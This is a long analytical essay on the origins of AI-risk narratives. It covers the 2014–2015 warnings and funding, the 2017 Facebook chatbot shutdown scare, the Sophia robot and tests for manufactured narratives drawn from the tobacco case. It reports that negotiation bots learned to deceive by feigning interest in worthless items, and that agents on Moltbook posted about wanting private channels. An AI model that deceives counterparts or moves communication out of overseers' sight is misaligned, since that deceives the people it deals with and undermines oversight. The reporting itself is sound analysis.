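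A few weeks earlier, in May 2014, Stephen Hawking and three other scientists, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, had written an article in *The Independent* that used the new film *Transcendence* as its starting point. They said AI could be the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity, and complained that hardly anyone outside a few small institutes was studying the risk. They named Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's institutes among these, so they plainly knew the community's work. Eden quotes only "the worst thing" from this article, which makes it sound more one-sided than it was. In December Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race".

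Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter in August 2014 and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In October he told an audience at MIT that with AI "we are summoning the demon". In February 2015, Sam Altman, president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He also recommended *Superintelligence* and called for government regulation. Their recommendations show that both men had taken the argument from Bostrom or at least thought his book made it well.

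In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a meeting in Puerto Rico for AI researchers and people worried about AI, and did not invite journalists. The institute was a new charity whose founders included Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer. The participants produced an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", and thousands of people signed it. The wording was mild enough that researchers who thought extinction unlikely could sign. A few days later Musk gave the institute $10 million for such research.

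Newspapers preferred the alarming version. Eden describes headlines about celebrated scientists predicting doom, and articles illustrated with Arnold Schwarzenegger's cyborg face. He reports that an American think tank attacked Musk and Hawking as "fear-mongering luddites". He thought this hostility had given the public a largely false impression that experts disagreed about whether the subject mattered. But some eminent experts did think the subject was a distraction, and a board member of Eden's own think tank worked at Bostrom's institute.

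The best-known of them was Andrew Ng, who had taught machine learning at Stanford and was then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu. In March 2015 he said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He thought superintelligence was too far away for anyone to usefully prepare for, and that talking about it drew attention away from people who would lose their jobs to automation.

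Ng's phrase "turning evil" misdescribes the argument about goals, which doesn't require a machine to be evil. His point about timing is stronger, because research on a machine that nobody knows how to build may turn out to be useless. Russell later replied that a better comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without working out what they would breathe there. Russell's comparison assumes that people are already on their way, which Ng disputed. Ng worked for a company that public fear of AI would have hurt, but his objection, like Bostrom's argument, has to be judged on its merits.

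### The ideas and the money

Open Philanthropy, which grew out of GiveWell, published the size and purpose of each of its grants, and other donors announced their largest gifts. The table lists the main grants and gifts alongside the dates of the ideas.

| Year | Ideas and events | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Vinge's singularity paper | No organisation to fund |
| 2000 | Joy's essay; Yudkowsky founds the Singularity Institute | The Atkinses support the institute, which intends to build AI |
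| 2002–2003 | Bostrom defines existential risk and uses the paperclip example | Small donations |
| 2006 | *Overcoming Bias* begins | The investor Peter Thiel offers to match $100,000 in gifts to the Singularity Institute |
| 2008 | Omohundro's basic AI drives | Thiel continues to give, eventually about $1.6 million in all |
| 2012 | Bostrom's fuller version of the argument | Tallinn puts up close to $200,000 for a centre on existential risk at Cambridge |
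| 2014 | *Superintelligence*; warnings from Hawking and Musk | |
| 2015 | Puerto Rico conference | Musk gives $10 million; Open Philanthropy adds about $1.2 million; the founders of OpenAI announce $1 billion in pledges |
| 2016 | | Open Philanthropy gives about $5.6 million to a new centre at Berkeley under Russell and $500,000 to MIRI |
| 2017 | | Open Philanthropy commits $30 million to OpenAI, $3.75 million to MIRI and about $2 million to Bostrom's institute |

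Most of the argument was in place by 2008, when the community relied on small donations and Thiel's support, and it was essentially complete by 2012. The large sums came later, so they cannot have paid for developing the argument, but they did pay for spreading it. Open Philanthropy's three commitments of 2017 total more than twenty times what Thiel gave MIRI over the years. In 2015 alone, the Future of Life Institute distributed about $7 million to 37 research projects, many of them at universities where such work had been a curiosity.

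Some of the totals are misleading. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, far short of the $1 billion it had announced. OpenAI also built AI, so donations to it did not only fund warnings about the technology. Thiel and Tallinn, two of the best-known donors to work on AI's dangers, also stood to profit from AI because they had invested in DeepMind, a London company founded in 2010 to build general AI.

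Open Philanthropy's history suggests that the argument attracted the money. Its funds came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Karnofsky, who later led its work on AI, began as one of the Singularity Institute's sharpest critics. In 2012 he published a long explanation of why he would not recommend giving to it, and asked why it hadn't considered software that only offers advice, as Google Maps does. He was still arguing this at the 2013 meeting, where he said the hardest problems would be easier to solve later, with better AI to help. MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014) records another long discussion the following January. Open Philanthropy made its first grant to MIRI four years after he published his criticism.

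The grant to OpenAI raised a different problem, a conflict of interest. It gave Karnofsky a seat on OpenAI's board. By then Amodei worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all this when it announced the grant, but the ties are still a good reason to question its judgement about the grant.

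### What the company founders had said

Some people accuse the heads of AI companies of exaggerating the danger of AI to sell their products. A common reply is that these executives were already worried before they ran the companies. The blog Astral Codex Ten claims that they gave "the exact same warnings before they had AI companies". The records support this claim better for some executives than for others.

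Altman's case is the simplest. He published his warning ten months before the announcement of OpenAI, and it is as strong as anything he has said since. Within three months, he was using the danger to justify a laboratory of his own. In a May 2015 email to Musk, later evidence in a lawsuit between them, he wrote that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first.

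Musk's warnings of 2014 also came before OpenAI. Before he became the AI industry's most famous critic, he had invested in DeepMind, which Google bought in January 2014, and in another AI company, Vicarious. Astral Codex Ten is therefore wrong to say that he had no business ventures in AI at the time. He told CNBC that June that he had invested to keep an eye on the technology and not to make money, which may well be true, and mentioned *The Terminator*.

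Amodei fits the claim least well. When he spent a day in October 2013 discussing whether AI might destroy the world, he was a biophysicist with no AI company to promote. He agreed that a machine devoted to making paperclips was possible in principle and called the idea logically consistent "within its assumptions". But he was there mainly as a sceptic, while Yudkowsky gave the warnings. According to MIRI's summary, Amodei and Steinhardt found the smiling-face kind of failure implausible. Amodei thought it should not be too hard to examine what a question-answering machine was doing, and pointed out that people could always shut it off. He also thought people would rally behind safety fairly easily, and cited the attention NASA gives to asteroids.

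Amodei's later record is closer to what Astral Codex Ten describes. He joined Ng's laboratory at Baidu in 2014 and then moved to Google, where in 2016 he was a lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. He and his co-authors discussed accidents such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase because nobody told it not to, and said that researchers could study these without invoking extreme scenarios. In July 2017, while working on safety at OpenAI, he told the podcast *80,000 Hours* that he wanted AI organisations to cooperate, but worried about whether this would last as more joined. Four years later, he and others founded Anthropic, which became a competitor of OpenAI.

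## Two news stories of 2017: Facebook's chatbots and Sophia the robot

Two AI stories of 2017 reached many people who had never heard of Bostrom or MIRI. In one, Facebook engineers supposedly panicked and shut down a pair of chatbots that had invented a secret language. In the other, Saudi Arabia made a talking robot called Sophia a citizen. The chatbot story grew as news outlets rewrote one another's articles, apparently without anyone planning it. Sophia's manufacturer, however, worked hard to put the robot in the news.

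### What the chatbots did

Researchers at Facebook and Georgia Tech wanted to train programs to bargain in ordinary English. Their paper, *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), describes a game in which two players divide a set of five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player has a private list of what the items are worth, and the values of the whole set add up to ten points. The players exchange messages, and then each states the agreed deal. If their statements conflict, or they give up after ten turns, both score nothing.

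The team paid online workers 15 cents a game to play against each other, collected 5,808 of these conversations and trained a neural network to imitate them. The network wrote fluent English but gave in too easily, so the researchers had programs practise against each other, and after each game adjusted the learner to make messages that led to a high score more likely. In one later game against a person, the book was worth six points to the program, the hat four and the balls nothing. The program held out for the book and the hat and scored ten, while the person took three balls worth two points each.

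That score did not depend on good English, so an odd phrase carried no penalty if a good deal followed. When the researchers let both programs learn at once, their wording drifted over thousands of games. In a sample that Facebook released, a program called Bob printed "i can i i everything else", and one called Alice printed "balls have zero to me to me to me", with several more repetitions of "to me".

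Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, said that a repeated word could stand for a number, so "the" said five times might mean five copies of an item. This is plausible, but the sample is too short to confirm it, and Alice hardly changes position between lines. A Facebook spokesperson said that conversations like this one sometimes ended in a deal. In the Language Log post *balls have zero to me to me to me to me*, the linguist Mark Liberman guessed that the supposed language was "a sort of PR stunt built on an experimental accident" and would leave no descendants.

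Lewis and colleagues dealt with the drift in two ways. They let only one of the two programs learn while the other kept imitating humans, and after every four rounds of practice they trained the learner on human conversations again. They found it more interesting that their programs had "learnt to deceive" by asking for a worthless item so they could later concede it. Quartz suggested that this was the more worrying result.

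### From a tweak to a panic

The paper mentions "divergence from human language" but does not print the exchange between Bob and Alice. Facebook's blog post of 14 June 2017 described the divergence more excitingly, saying the agents had "developed their own language for negotiating". The news agency AFP reported the research that day as a story about bargaining. Adrienne LaFrance of *The Atlantic* then noticed what she called "a buried line" about the language. Poetry Foundation's *Machines Develop Non-Human Language* (2017) picked up her article and said the potential for poetry could be great.

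LaFrance printed the sample in a second article on 20 June, which Nextgov reprinted as *What an AI's Non-Human Language Actually Looks Like* (2017). She wrote that the researchers "had to tweak their model" so they could follow the conversation. She reported no emergency, though some of her readers had already found the idea frightening.

On 14 July the design site Co.Design ran a longer piece headed "AI Is Inventing Languages Humans Can't Understand. Should We Stop It?" The text under the headline ended "Then they stopped it" (MetaFilter, *AI Is Inventing Languages Humans Can't Understand. Should We Stop It?*, 2017). The article was calm in tone. It quoted Lewis saying that the team wanted "bots who could talk to people", and explained that Facebook had therefore required them to use plain English. A reader who saw only the headline could easily think that Facebook had stopped the AI.

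Digital Journal made that change explicit later in July, in an article that a blog copied as *Researchers @ Facebook shut down AI that invented its own language* (2017). According to the article, the researchers shut the system down when they realised it was no longer using English. The reason was still roughly right, but the researchers had only ended some experiments and changed the training.

By 28 July the reported reason for the shutdown had changed too. EEJournal (2017), an electronics trade publication, used the Digital Journal headline for a short summary saying that the researchers acted because the system "prompted concerns we could lose control of AI". IFLScience's *Facebook AIs Develop Their Own Language That No Human Can Understand* said instead that the AI was "so good at its job that the plug was pulled".

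The Indian fact-checking service BOOM traced how the story spread in Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook “shutting” its AI* (2017). The website Inquisitr published a version on 29 July that compared the bots to Skynet. Tech Times linked to Inquisitr the next day, the news agency IANS cited Tech Times, and most Indian outlets took the story from IANS. The Tech Times phrase "because things got out of hand" appeared in FactorDaily and in Gadgets 360's *Facebook Shuts Down AI System After Bots Create Language Humans Can't Understand*.

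By 31 July, seventeen days after the Co.Design article, the technology site BGR had run the headline "Facebook engineers panic, pull plug on AI after bots develop their own language". The same day, *The Independent* reported that Facebook "has shut down two artificial intelligences", in an opening reproduced in Kirkpatrick's *Facebook’s artificial intelligence robots shut down after they start talking* (2017). Other British papers followed on 1 August. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) notes that *The Sun* asked "Are machines taking over?" and that Australia's Seven News announced an "artificial intelligence emergency".

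Small mistakes also show that even the journalists who got the main point right were partly working from an earlier article. Bob's opening line has one "can" in *The Atlantic* but two in Co.Design, and the doubled word reappears in the BBC's article debunking the scare. Co.Design also called the system a "generative adversarial network", which is a different technique, and Gizmodo repeated the error in its own correction of the story.

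### The researchers' correction

Batra responded on his Facebook page on 31 July, calling the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible". He said that bots inventing languages was an established research subject, and that changing an experiment's settings was not the same as unplugging an AI. If it were, he said, every AI researcher would be shutting down AI whenever they stopped a job on a machine. Lewis told Snopes that there had been "no panic" and that the project was still going. He said the team had stopped some experiments because the bots were not using words as people do. Facebook had not issued a statement when BOOM wrote its account.

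Corrections appeared quickly. Gizmodo published one on 31 July, and the BBC, The Register and Quartz followed within about a day. *The Independent* added a line denying that the researchers had been afraid, which survives in Osho News' repost, *FB shuts down AI robots after they start talking to each other*. But correcting the motive did not always remove the claim of a shutdown. Business Standard's *Media coverage of Facebook AI malfunction irresponsible* (2017) shows that when IANS reported Batra's complaint on 2 August, the agency still described Facebook as having shut down one of its systems.

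It is unclear how many people who saw the scare later saw a correction. The corrections did not stop the false version from spreading. Four years later, Misbar's *Facebook Did Not Shut Down Chatbots Out of Panic* (2021) found recent posts that repeated it and gained hundreds of interactions. In early 2026, AI agents on a social network called Moltbook posted about wanting private channels, and the press again reported that machines were plotting in secret. Batra told Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, that the agents had no doubt learned from text that included coverage of his own experiment, and he called the result "an echo of an echo of an echo".

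### Why nobody had to plan it

An outlet that covers a story late has to give people a reason to click on its version, and a headline with "panic" does that better than one with "tweak". Editors had made a similar choice in 1946, when the *Baltimore Sun* left ENIAC's two weeks of work out of its headline. In 2017 outlets competed faster and most had no new facts, so a stronger headline was one of the few things they could add.

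Reporters who copied earlier articles skipped the checking that would have exposed the mistake. The paper was free to read, and Lewis and Batra had already given Co.Design their explanation. A reporter who took the story from IANS was relying on Tech Times, which relied on Inquisitr, which had selected the strange dialogue from Co.Design. Each article appeared to confirm the last, but all of them depended on the same few quotations.

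Pictures then added menace that the text lacked. Bob and Alice were programs that produced typed messages, so there was nothing to photograph. *The Sun* used pictures of scary-looking androids, according to Citi 97.3 FM's *The ‘creepy Facebook AI’ story that captivated the media* (2017), a reprint of the BBC's article. A repost called *Facebook Shut Down AI After It Invented Its Own Language* (2017) used an AFP photograph of Han, a robot that had nothing to do with Facebook. Han had a human face and had taken part in a staged discussion in Hong Kong that July about the future of humanity.

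Timing probably helped the chatbot story spread. On 15 July Elon Musk told American state governors that AI was a fundamental risk to civilisation. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, called such talk "pretty irresponsible" on 24 July, and Musk replied that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited. The BBC suggested that this quarrel revived the chatbot story. IANS placed the incident a few days after the quarrel, although Facebook had already described it in June.

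Facebook had some responsibility as well. Its blog post said the bots could "think intelligently about what to say" and matched human negotiators. But in the paper, people reached a deal with the most aggressive version in only 57% of games, often preferring to walk away with nothing. Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher, told The Register that corporate laboratories were promoting their results in a way most scientists would once have found unbecoming.

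Headline competition, copying and stock pictures are enough to explain how the story changed, because each exaggeration appears in an article whose publisher wanted readers. Someone may still have promoted the story deliberately, but there is no sign of a campaign, and one would explain little more. Facebook, the only company directly involved, had an obvious interest in a reassuring story, since its chief executive was telling the public not to worry.

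### Sophia's performances

David Hanson, who had once worked for Disney, founded Hanson Robotics, the Hong Kong company that made Han. The company's best-known robot was Sophia, first shown in public in 2016. Small motors under a rubbery skin gave Sophia dozens of facial expressions, and cameras helped it turn towards people and follow their faces.

The company's chief scientist, Ben Goertzel, described several ways of producing the robot's speech. For a formal appearance, people could write the words in advance and the robot would recite them with suitable expressions. In casual conversation, a dialogue system chose prepared replies to match what someone had said, a more elaborate version of ELIZA's method. Goertzel's team also connected the robot to OpenCog, an experimental reasoning system that he hoped would lead to general intelligence. Television viewers could not tell which method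 was in use, and the robot's moving face must have strengthened the ELIZA effect.

Hanson encouraged the generous interpretation. In a CNBC interview in March 2016, he jokingly asked Sophia whether it wanted to destroy humans, and it replied, "OK. I will destroy humans." News sites repeated the line for years. In April 2017 he told the American talk-show host Jimmy Fallon that Sophia was "basically alive".

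On 25 October 2017, the journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin interviewed Sophia on stage at an investment conference in Riyadh and announced that Saudi Arabia had given it citizenship. The announcement did not make clear what rights or duties a robot citizen would have. Critics pointed out that Sophia appeared with its head uncovered and without a male guardian, while Saudi women lived under strict rules about both. The gesture suited the government, which was trying to attract foreign money and had just announced Neom, a planned city full of new technology.

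Goertzel was more candid than Hanson when *The Verge* questioned him that November. He said he would not call any of Sophia's abilities human-level general intelligence and that it was not ideal for people to think they were. But he also found the impression useful. He said nobody understood him when he explained his logic engine, whereas "a beautiful smiling robot face" gave people the feeling that such intelligence might be near. He had a financial reason to want that feeling to spread, because he was launching SingularityNET, an online market for AI services, which raised about $36 million by selling digital tokens in December.

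In January 2018 Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, reacted angrily to an interview with Sophia on the website Tech Insider. He called the robot "Potemkin AI" and accused the site of being complicit in a scam. Sophia's Twitter account posted that it was "a bit hurt". LeCun replied that the robot had no feelings or opinions and understood nothing it said, and that people were being deceived by a puppet.

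LeCun worked for a company with its own reputation in AI to protect, but his description of the performances agrees with much of what Goertzel had told *The Verge*. "Scam" is harsher than the evidence supports, because Hanson Robotics had built a mechanically impressive machine, some of its software was public, and Goertzel explained the system to reporters who asked. The deception was in the performances, where nobody told the audience who had written the lines, and in remarks such as "basically alive".

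Sophia is a much better candidate for a manufactured story than the Facebook scare. Hanson Robotics created the character, arranged its appearances and stood to gain from the attention. The full chatbot paper and its code were public from the start, and the researchers tried to stop the exaggeration within days of its peak. Hanson Robotics used its fictional character to deny LeCun's criticism, and the denial repeated the claim he was criticising. The company later described Sophia on its website as partly a "human-crafted science fiction character". That description is fair, but it would have been more useful when Sophia appeared on Fallon's show.

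Even so, the company needed broadcasters and conference organisers to promote Sophia. They invited the robot because it supplied both a picture and a quotation, and many interviewers treated it as a guest. The character they were promoting was mostly friendly. When Sorkin raised the danger of robots in Riyadh, Sophia told him he had been reading too much Elon Musk.

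## How to test a claim that a narrative was manufactured

A company can invent a character such as Sophia and profit from the publicity without having created the public's ideas about robots. Anyone who says a narrative was manufactured has to prove intent, coordination, concealment and an effect on how widely it spread.

Intent means that the people responsible set out to spread the narrative. The newspapers behind the Facebook chatbot panic apparently wanted to attract readers, not to make the public afraid of AI. Coordination means that the people involved agreed on what to do. Ten companies may say the same thing only because they have the same interests. Concealment means that they hid who was behind the narrative, unlike a trade association that advertises under its own name. Effect is the hardest to prove, because it depends on what would have happened without the campaign, which nobody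 can observe.

A narrative can be manufactured even if it is true and its promoters believe it. Someone who secretly pays people to repeat a story he believes could meet all four conditions. Private disbelief is strong evidence of bad intent, but an accuser doesn't need it to show that a narrative was manufactured.

Four other explanations compete with manufacture, and each predicts different evidence.

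| Explanation | What happened | Evidence to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Independent invention | Several people reached the same idea from similar circumstances | Similar ideas, but no contact or shared wording |
| Inheritance | A later teller took the story from an earlier one | Citation, acknowledgement or copied wording |
| Sincere advocacy | People who believed the story paid or campaigned to spread it | Private statements that match public ones, and sponsors who usually give their names |
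| Opportunistic adoption | People took up an existing story because it served their interests | A story older than the interest, and promotion that starts when it becomes useful |
| Manufacture | People secretly agreed to spread a story that would have had a smaller audience | Plans, hidden payments and a larger audience than the story had without them |

More than one explanation can be true of the same person. Sam Altman's 2015 warning, which he soon used to justify his own laboratory, fits inheritance, sincere advocacy and opportunism.

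### The cigarette companies' campaign

The best way to find out how well the tests work is to try them on a case where the answer is already known. The American cigarette industry is a good choice because its own files became evidence in court.

In December 1953 the heads of most of the big American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York, alarmed by studies linking smoking to lung cancer. PBS's *A Council of War* dates the meeting to 15 December, while Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* dates it to 14 December and names Paul Hahn, president of the American Tobacco Company, as the organiser. The companies hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, whose memo records that the companies wanted a campaign that was "entirely 'pro cigarette' in nature".

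On 4 January 1954 the tobacco companies published a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in 448 newspapers. *TIRC Announced* reproduces the text. The companies said there was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes" of lung cancer and that they believed their products were "not injurious to health". They also promised to pay for research, with advice from disinterested scientists, through a new Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which Hill & Knowlton ran.

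The US government sued the tobacco companies in 1999. After a nine-month trial with almost 14,000 exhibits, Judge Gladys Kessler (2006), in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, found that they had carried out a scheme to defraud smokers. CNNMoney (2006) reported that she dated the conspiracy to the Plaza meeting. She rejected the government's charge that the companies had deliberately kept less hazardous cigarettes off the market. An appeals court upheld most of her decision in 2009, and according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, et al*, the Supreme Court declined to hear further appeals in June 2010.

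### First appearances and copied words

The simplest test is to find when the story first appeared. If it was already widespread before the supposed campaign began, the campaign can't have created it. But an early date doesn't show how many people knew the story, and a later campaign may still have multiplied its audience.

The earliest known appearance also depends on how hard people have looked. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* points out that sugar companies set up a foundation in 1943 to fund research that would help them, eleven years before the tobacco industry formed its research committee. Yet writers have sometimes credited the tobacco industry with inventing the practice of paying for research to influence science. The tobacco committee hired the sugar foundation's first scientific director, Robert Hockett, in 1954. *The sugar industry's efforts to manipulate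 research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity* argues that many of the tobacco industry's methods came directly from the sugar industry. Hockett could have carried them from one to the other, but his job history alone can't show what he taught his new colleagues.

An old story can still be part of a deliberate, secret campaign, so a test that required the story to be new would miss the cigarette companies' campaign. *Medicine and the Public* describes how Sir Ernest Kennaway, a British researcher, pointed to a connection between smoking and lung cancer in work published in 1947, which carried little weight because scientists of the time distrusted explanations based on statistical correlations. Doubt therefore existed before the Plaza meeting. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* describes the companies' strategy as amplifying the sceptics, partly by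 funding science. Similarly, the fact that Samuel Butler wrote about machine takeover in 1863 does not by itself refute a critic who claims that the AI narrative was manufactured.

Citations and copied text show who took a story from whom. Copied mistakes, like the extra "can" in reports on Facebook's chatbots, are especially good evidence, since two people are unlikely to make the same odd mistake independently. But copying doesn't establish motive, and sources with no shared wording may still be connected, because people also pick up ideas in conversation.

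Shared text is better evidence of manufacture when supposedly independent authors turn out to have had the same ghostwriter. *British American Tobacco ghost-wrote reports on tobacco advertising bans* describes such a case in reports issued by the International Advertising Association and J. J. Boddewyn. Boddewyn did not disclose his industry links in the association's 1983 and 1986 reports. Evidence of those links came from company files, including a Philip Morris memo requesting $6,000 for him to write a report rebutting claims that the company aimed its marketing at children. A reader with only the published reports would have had no draft to compare them with.

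### Coordinated accounts

On social media, investigators can look for accounts that behave too much alike, such as those that post identical text, were opened on the same day, or repeatedly share the same links within seconds of each other. They then need to work out how often this would happen by chance.

Suppose 10,000 people each share the same article at a random minute of the day. Any two of them have a 1 in 1,440 chance of choosing the same minute. There are about 50 million pairs, so chance alone would produce roughly 35,000 matches. If everyone shares three articles, each on a different day, a given pair has about a 1 in 3 billion chance of matching every time, so probably no pair will. A group of accounts that matches on all three deserves investigation.

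Real people don't share articles at random times, because they wake up at similar hours and respond to the same breaking news. Fans or campaign members may also all post a suggested message at an agreed time. A better baseline than random timing is how ordinary users behave when they discuss an equally popular subject. But outside researchers usually see only public posts, while the platform can also check which accounts share a device or telephone number. An operator can also defeat a search for copied text by having a chatbot reword every post.

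This method can establish coordination, and sometimes concealment if the accounts pretend to belong to unrelated people. It can't show that anyone believed the posts, since even a thousand fake accounts may have few readers outside their own network. It is also useless for the cigarette campaign of 1954 and most of the history of stories about AI, which spread in print and on film.

### Money and its timing

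Payments show that someone had the means to spread a story and cared enough to pay. The dates of the payments can rule out some explanations. For example, the large donations for work on AI risk came too late to have paid for inventing the argument.

It is much harder to prove anything from a grant that comes before favourable coverage. Sincere donors also hope for publicity. The newspaper might have covered the subject anyway, or the donor and the editor may have been responding to the same event.

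How money is paid often reveals more than the amount. The Department of Justice's brief *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*, which summarised the trial court's findings for the Supreme Court, gives examples of open and hidden funding. Tobacco companies paid more than $600 million to the Tobacco Institute, their trade association and main public voice, but members normally fund a trade association's work. Indoor Air International, by contrast, presented itself as a learned society, although Philip Morris and British American Tobacco funded it and an industry law firm ran it. The bills went through the law firm "to avoid any direct connection to the industry."

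The hidden route is good evidence of concealment because arranging it took extra trouble. Anonymity alone is weaker evidence, since some donors to ordinary charities also want it.

### Private papers and public statements

Internal documents are the best evidence because a single memo can show intent, coordination and concealment. According to the D.C. Circuit's ruling in *USA v. Council for Tobacco Research, et al* (2009), the cigarette companies agreed from the start that none of them would advertise its brand as safer than the others. In a planning memo, their public relations firm promised that no one would claim a filter or an extra length of butt made a cigarette less likely to cause "you-know-what".

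That agreement is hard to explain if each company was separately following its own interests. Each would have gained customers by claiming to sell the safest cigarette, but none made that claim.

Later documents describe the strategy openly. SourceWatch, a wiki, quotes a 1972 memo in which a Tobacco Institute publicist said the industry had spent nearly twenty years "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it".

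Documents like these rarely reach outsiders. Between 1950 and 1970 the companies fought hundreds of lawsuits and disclosed only a few thousand internal papers. A critic in 1970 who accused them of running a deceptive campaign would have been right, but could have proved little of it. The documents that do emerge can also mislead, because an opponent may have released only the worst ones, or a junior employee's proposal may never have become company policy.

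Private papers also let investigators compare what people said in public with what they knew. The comparison works best when the public statement and the private record come from the same person at about the same time. In 1971 Joseph Cullman, the president of Philip Morris, said on television that cigarettes posed no hazard to pregnant women or their babies, although his head of research had given him contrary information two years earlier.

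Most of the evidence about the executives was less direct. The appeals judges accepted that the trial court could infer what the executives knew from the research and memos circulating in their companies. But the judges doubted "collective intent", under which a company could intend to deceive even if no single employee did. If a chemist knows that a product is dangerous and a publicist unaware of the chemist's work calls it safe, the company has made a false statement, but the publicist hasn't lied. Anyone who says that "the AI industry knew" something has the same problem, and needs to name a person who knew it and made or approved a statement contradicting it.

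In its petition to the Supreme Court, R.J. Reynolds (2010) argued that the companies had expressed opinions in a continuing scientific dispute, and that nobody had alleged or found that any individual had said something he believed to be false. The first argument is strongest for the early years. Kessler herself concluded that scientists had reached no consensus before 1964, so the companies were partly right in 1954 to say that the authorities disagreed.

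But she also found that the companies had recognised the link in their own documents in the 1950s and kept calling it an open question for more than forty years. According to the appeals court, the trial judge had found direct evidence that some company representatives knowingly said untrue things, which is hard to reconcile with the claim about individuals. The Tobacco Institute's head of public relations warned its president that people might accuse them of "making false or misleading statements to promote the sale of cigarettes."

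A mismatch between a person's private and public statements is weaker evidence of insincerity when the statements were made years apart, because people change their minds. Nor does it prove sincerity if the statements match, since people also try to impress colleagues and investors in private.

### Audiences the campaign missed

A researcher can measure a campaign's effect by comparing people it reached with similar people it didn't. The Frank Statement ran in 448 newspapers, so a researcher could check whether smokers quit sooner in towns without those papers. The comparison would be fair only if the towns were otherwise alike, and they probably weren't, because advertisers choose the papers whose readers are most useful to them.

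Comparisons with other countries have similar problems. *Promoting smoking and fighting cancer in Australian migrant newspapers, 1930–60* found that by 1957 some of these newspapers were reporting the danger plainly. *Elefthera Phoni*, for example, told its Greek readers that smokers were known to have a higher death rate from lung cancer. This suggests that the news could spread clearly where the American advertisements didn't reach. It doesn't show that American smokers would have believed the news sooner without those advertisements, or that the newspapers' own readers believed it.

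West Germany would be a poor comparison because its own cigarette industry was also responding to the research, so people who missed one campaign may have heard another. *Inhaling Democracy* explains that the industry already had experience resisting the Nazis' anti-smoking campaigns.

The cigarette case easily passes the tests for intent, coordination and concealment, but the trial didn't settle how much effect the American campaign had. To prove mail fraud, the government had to show that there was a scheme to defraud and that the defendants used the mail to further it. It did not have to show how many people kept smoking because of the campaign. It is still reasonable to think that forty years of well-funded reassurance had an effect.

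### Thirty years of AI in the *New York Times*

Another way to look for an effect is to count how often a story appears over time. Fast and Horvitz (2017), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, did this with more than 3 million *New York Times* articles from January 1986 to May 2016. They found just over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot".

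Three paid online workers read each paragraph. They rated how relevant it was to AI and how optimistic or pessimistic it was, then marked which hopes and concerns from a list it contained. One concern on the list was loss of control, with Skynet as an example. The researchers discarded irrelevant paragraphs and grouped the rest by article and year.

The share of articles that discussed AI fell to its lowest point in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period, and both kinds increased after 2009. The share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control more than tripled between the 1980s and recent years. Hopes for AI in healthcare and fears for jobs also grew.

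The figures for loss of control are rough. The workers found only 231 mentions in thirty years, and the researchers counted a concern as present if even one of the three workers marked it. When the researchers checked this rule on a different concern, military uses of AI, about one in five of the marked paragraphs did not contain that concern. Articles that made fun of the idea of losing control could also count, because the workers marked whether a concern was present, not whether the writer shared it.

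Fast and Horvitz checked whether the trend went beyond one newspaper by training a program on the workers' labels and running it on Reddit posts about AI. Concern about loss of control followed a similar path there from 2010 to 2015, so an editorial quirk at the *Times* is a less likely explanation. But Reddit users read the news, so the two sources aren't independent.

Fast and Horvitz say the cause of the rise in AI coverage is "unclear". They note that the rise followed rapid progress in neural networks and a front-page story about a meeting at Asilomar in California, where computer scientists discussed the long-term future of AI. Horvitz had co-chaired the panel that held the meeting, so he was writing partly about the effects of his own work. Scientists who hold a meeting and discuss it with a reporter may well increase coverage of their concerns, but they are not hiding anything.

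The dates rule out some causes. *Superintelligence* and Elon Musk's warnings came out in 2014, so they can't have started the rise in coverage that began in 2009, though they may have made it steeper. If a campaign to frighten people had caused most of the new coverage, pessimistic articles should also have become more common relative to optimistic ones, and in general they didn't. This is weaker evidence against a campaign about loss of control, because that concern did become more common, and a campaign could have promoted it without changing the overall balance.

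The counts can't separate the effects of improving neural networks, scientists' expressions of concern and the growth of technology companies, because all three occurred within the same few years. The series also offers little evidence of where the narrative came from, because it starts eighteen years after *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Fast and Horvitz tried to extend it back to 1956 using short summaries of articles, but found only 40 that mentioned AI, the first from 1977.

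### How far should evidence change anyone's mind?

Bayes' rule is a way to combine pieces of evidence. One starts with the odds of one explanation against another before considering the evidence. For each piece, one estimates how likely it would be under each explanation, divides the first probability by the second, and multiplies the odds by the result. Evidence that is almost equally likely under both explanations hardly changes the odds, however suspicious it looks.

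Suppose someone thinks a campaign is four times as likely to be sincere advocacy as manufacture, so the odds of manufacture are 1 to 4. A donor then makes a grant, and favourable coverage follows. In this invented example, the probability of this is 0.8 if the narrative was manufactured and 0.6 if the donor is sincere. Later an investigator finds a memo ordering staff to hide the source of the money. The probability of finding such a memo is 0.2 if the narrative was manufactured and 0.002 if the advocacy is sincere.

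| Evidence | Chance if manufactured | Chance if sincere | Multiply odds by | New odds | Probability of manufacture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 1 to 4 | 20% |
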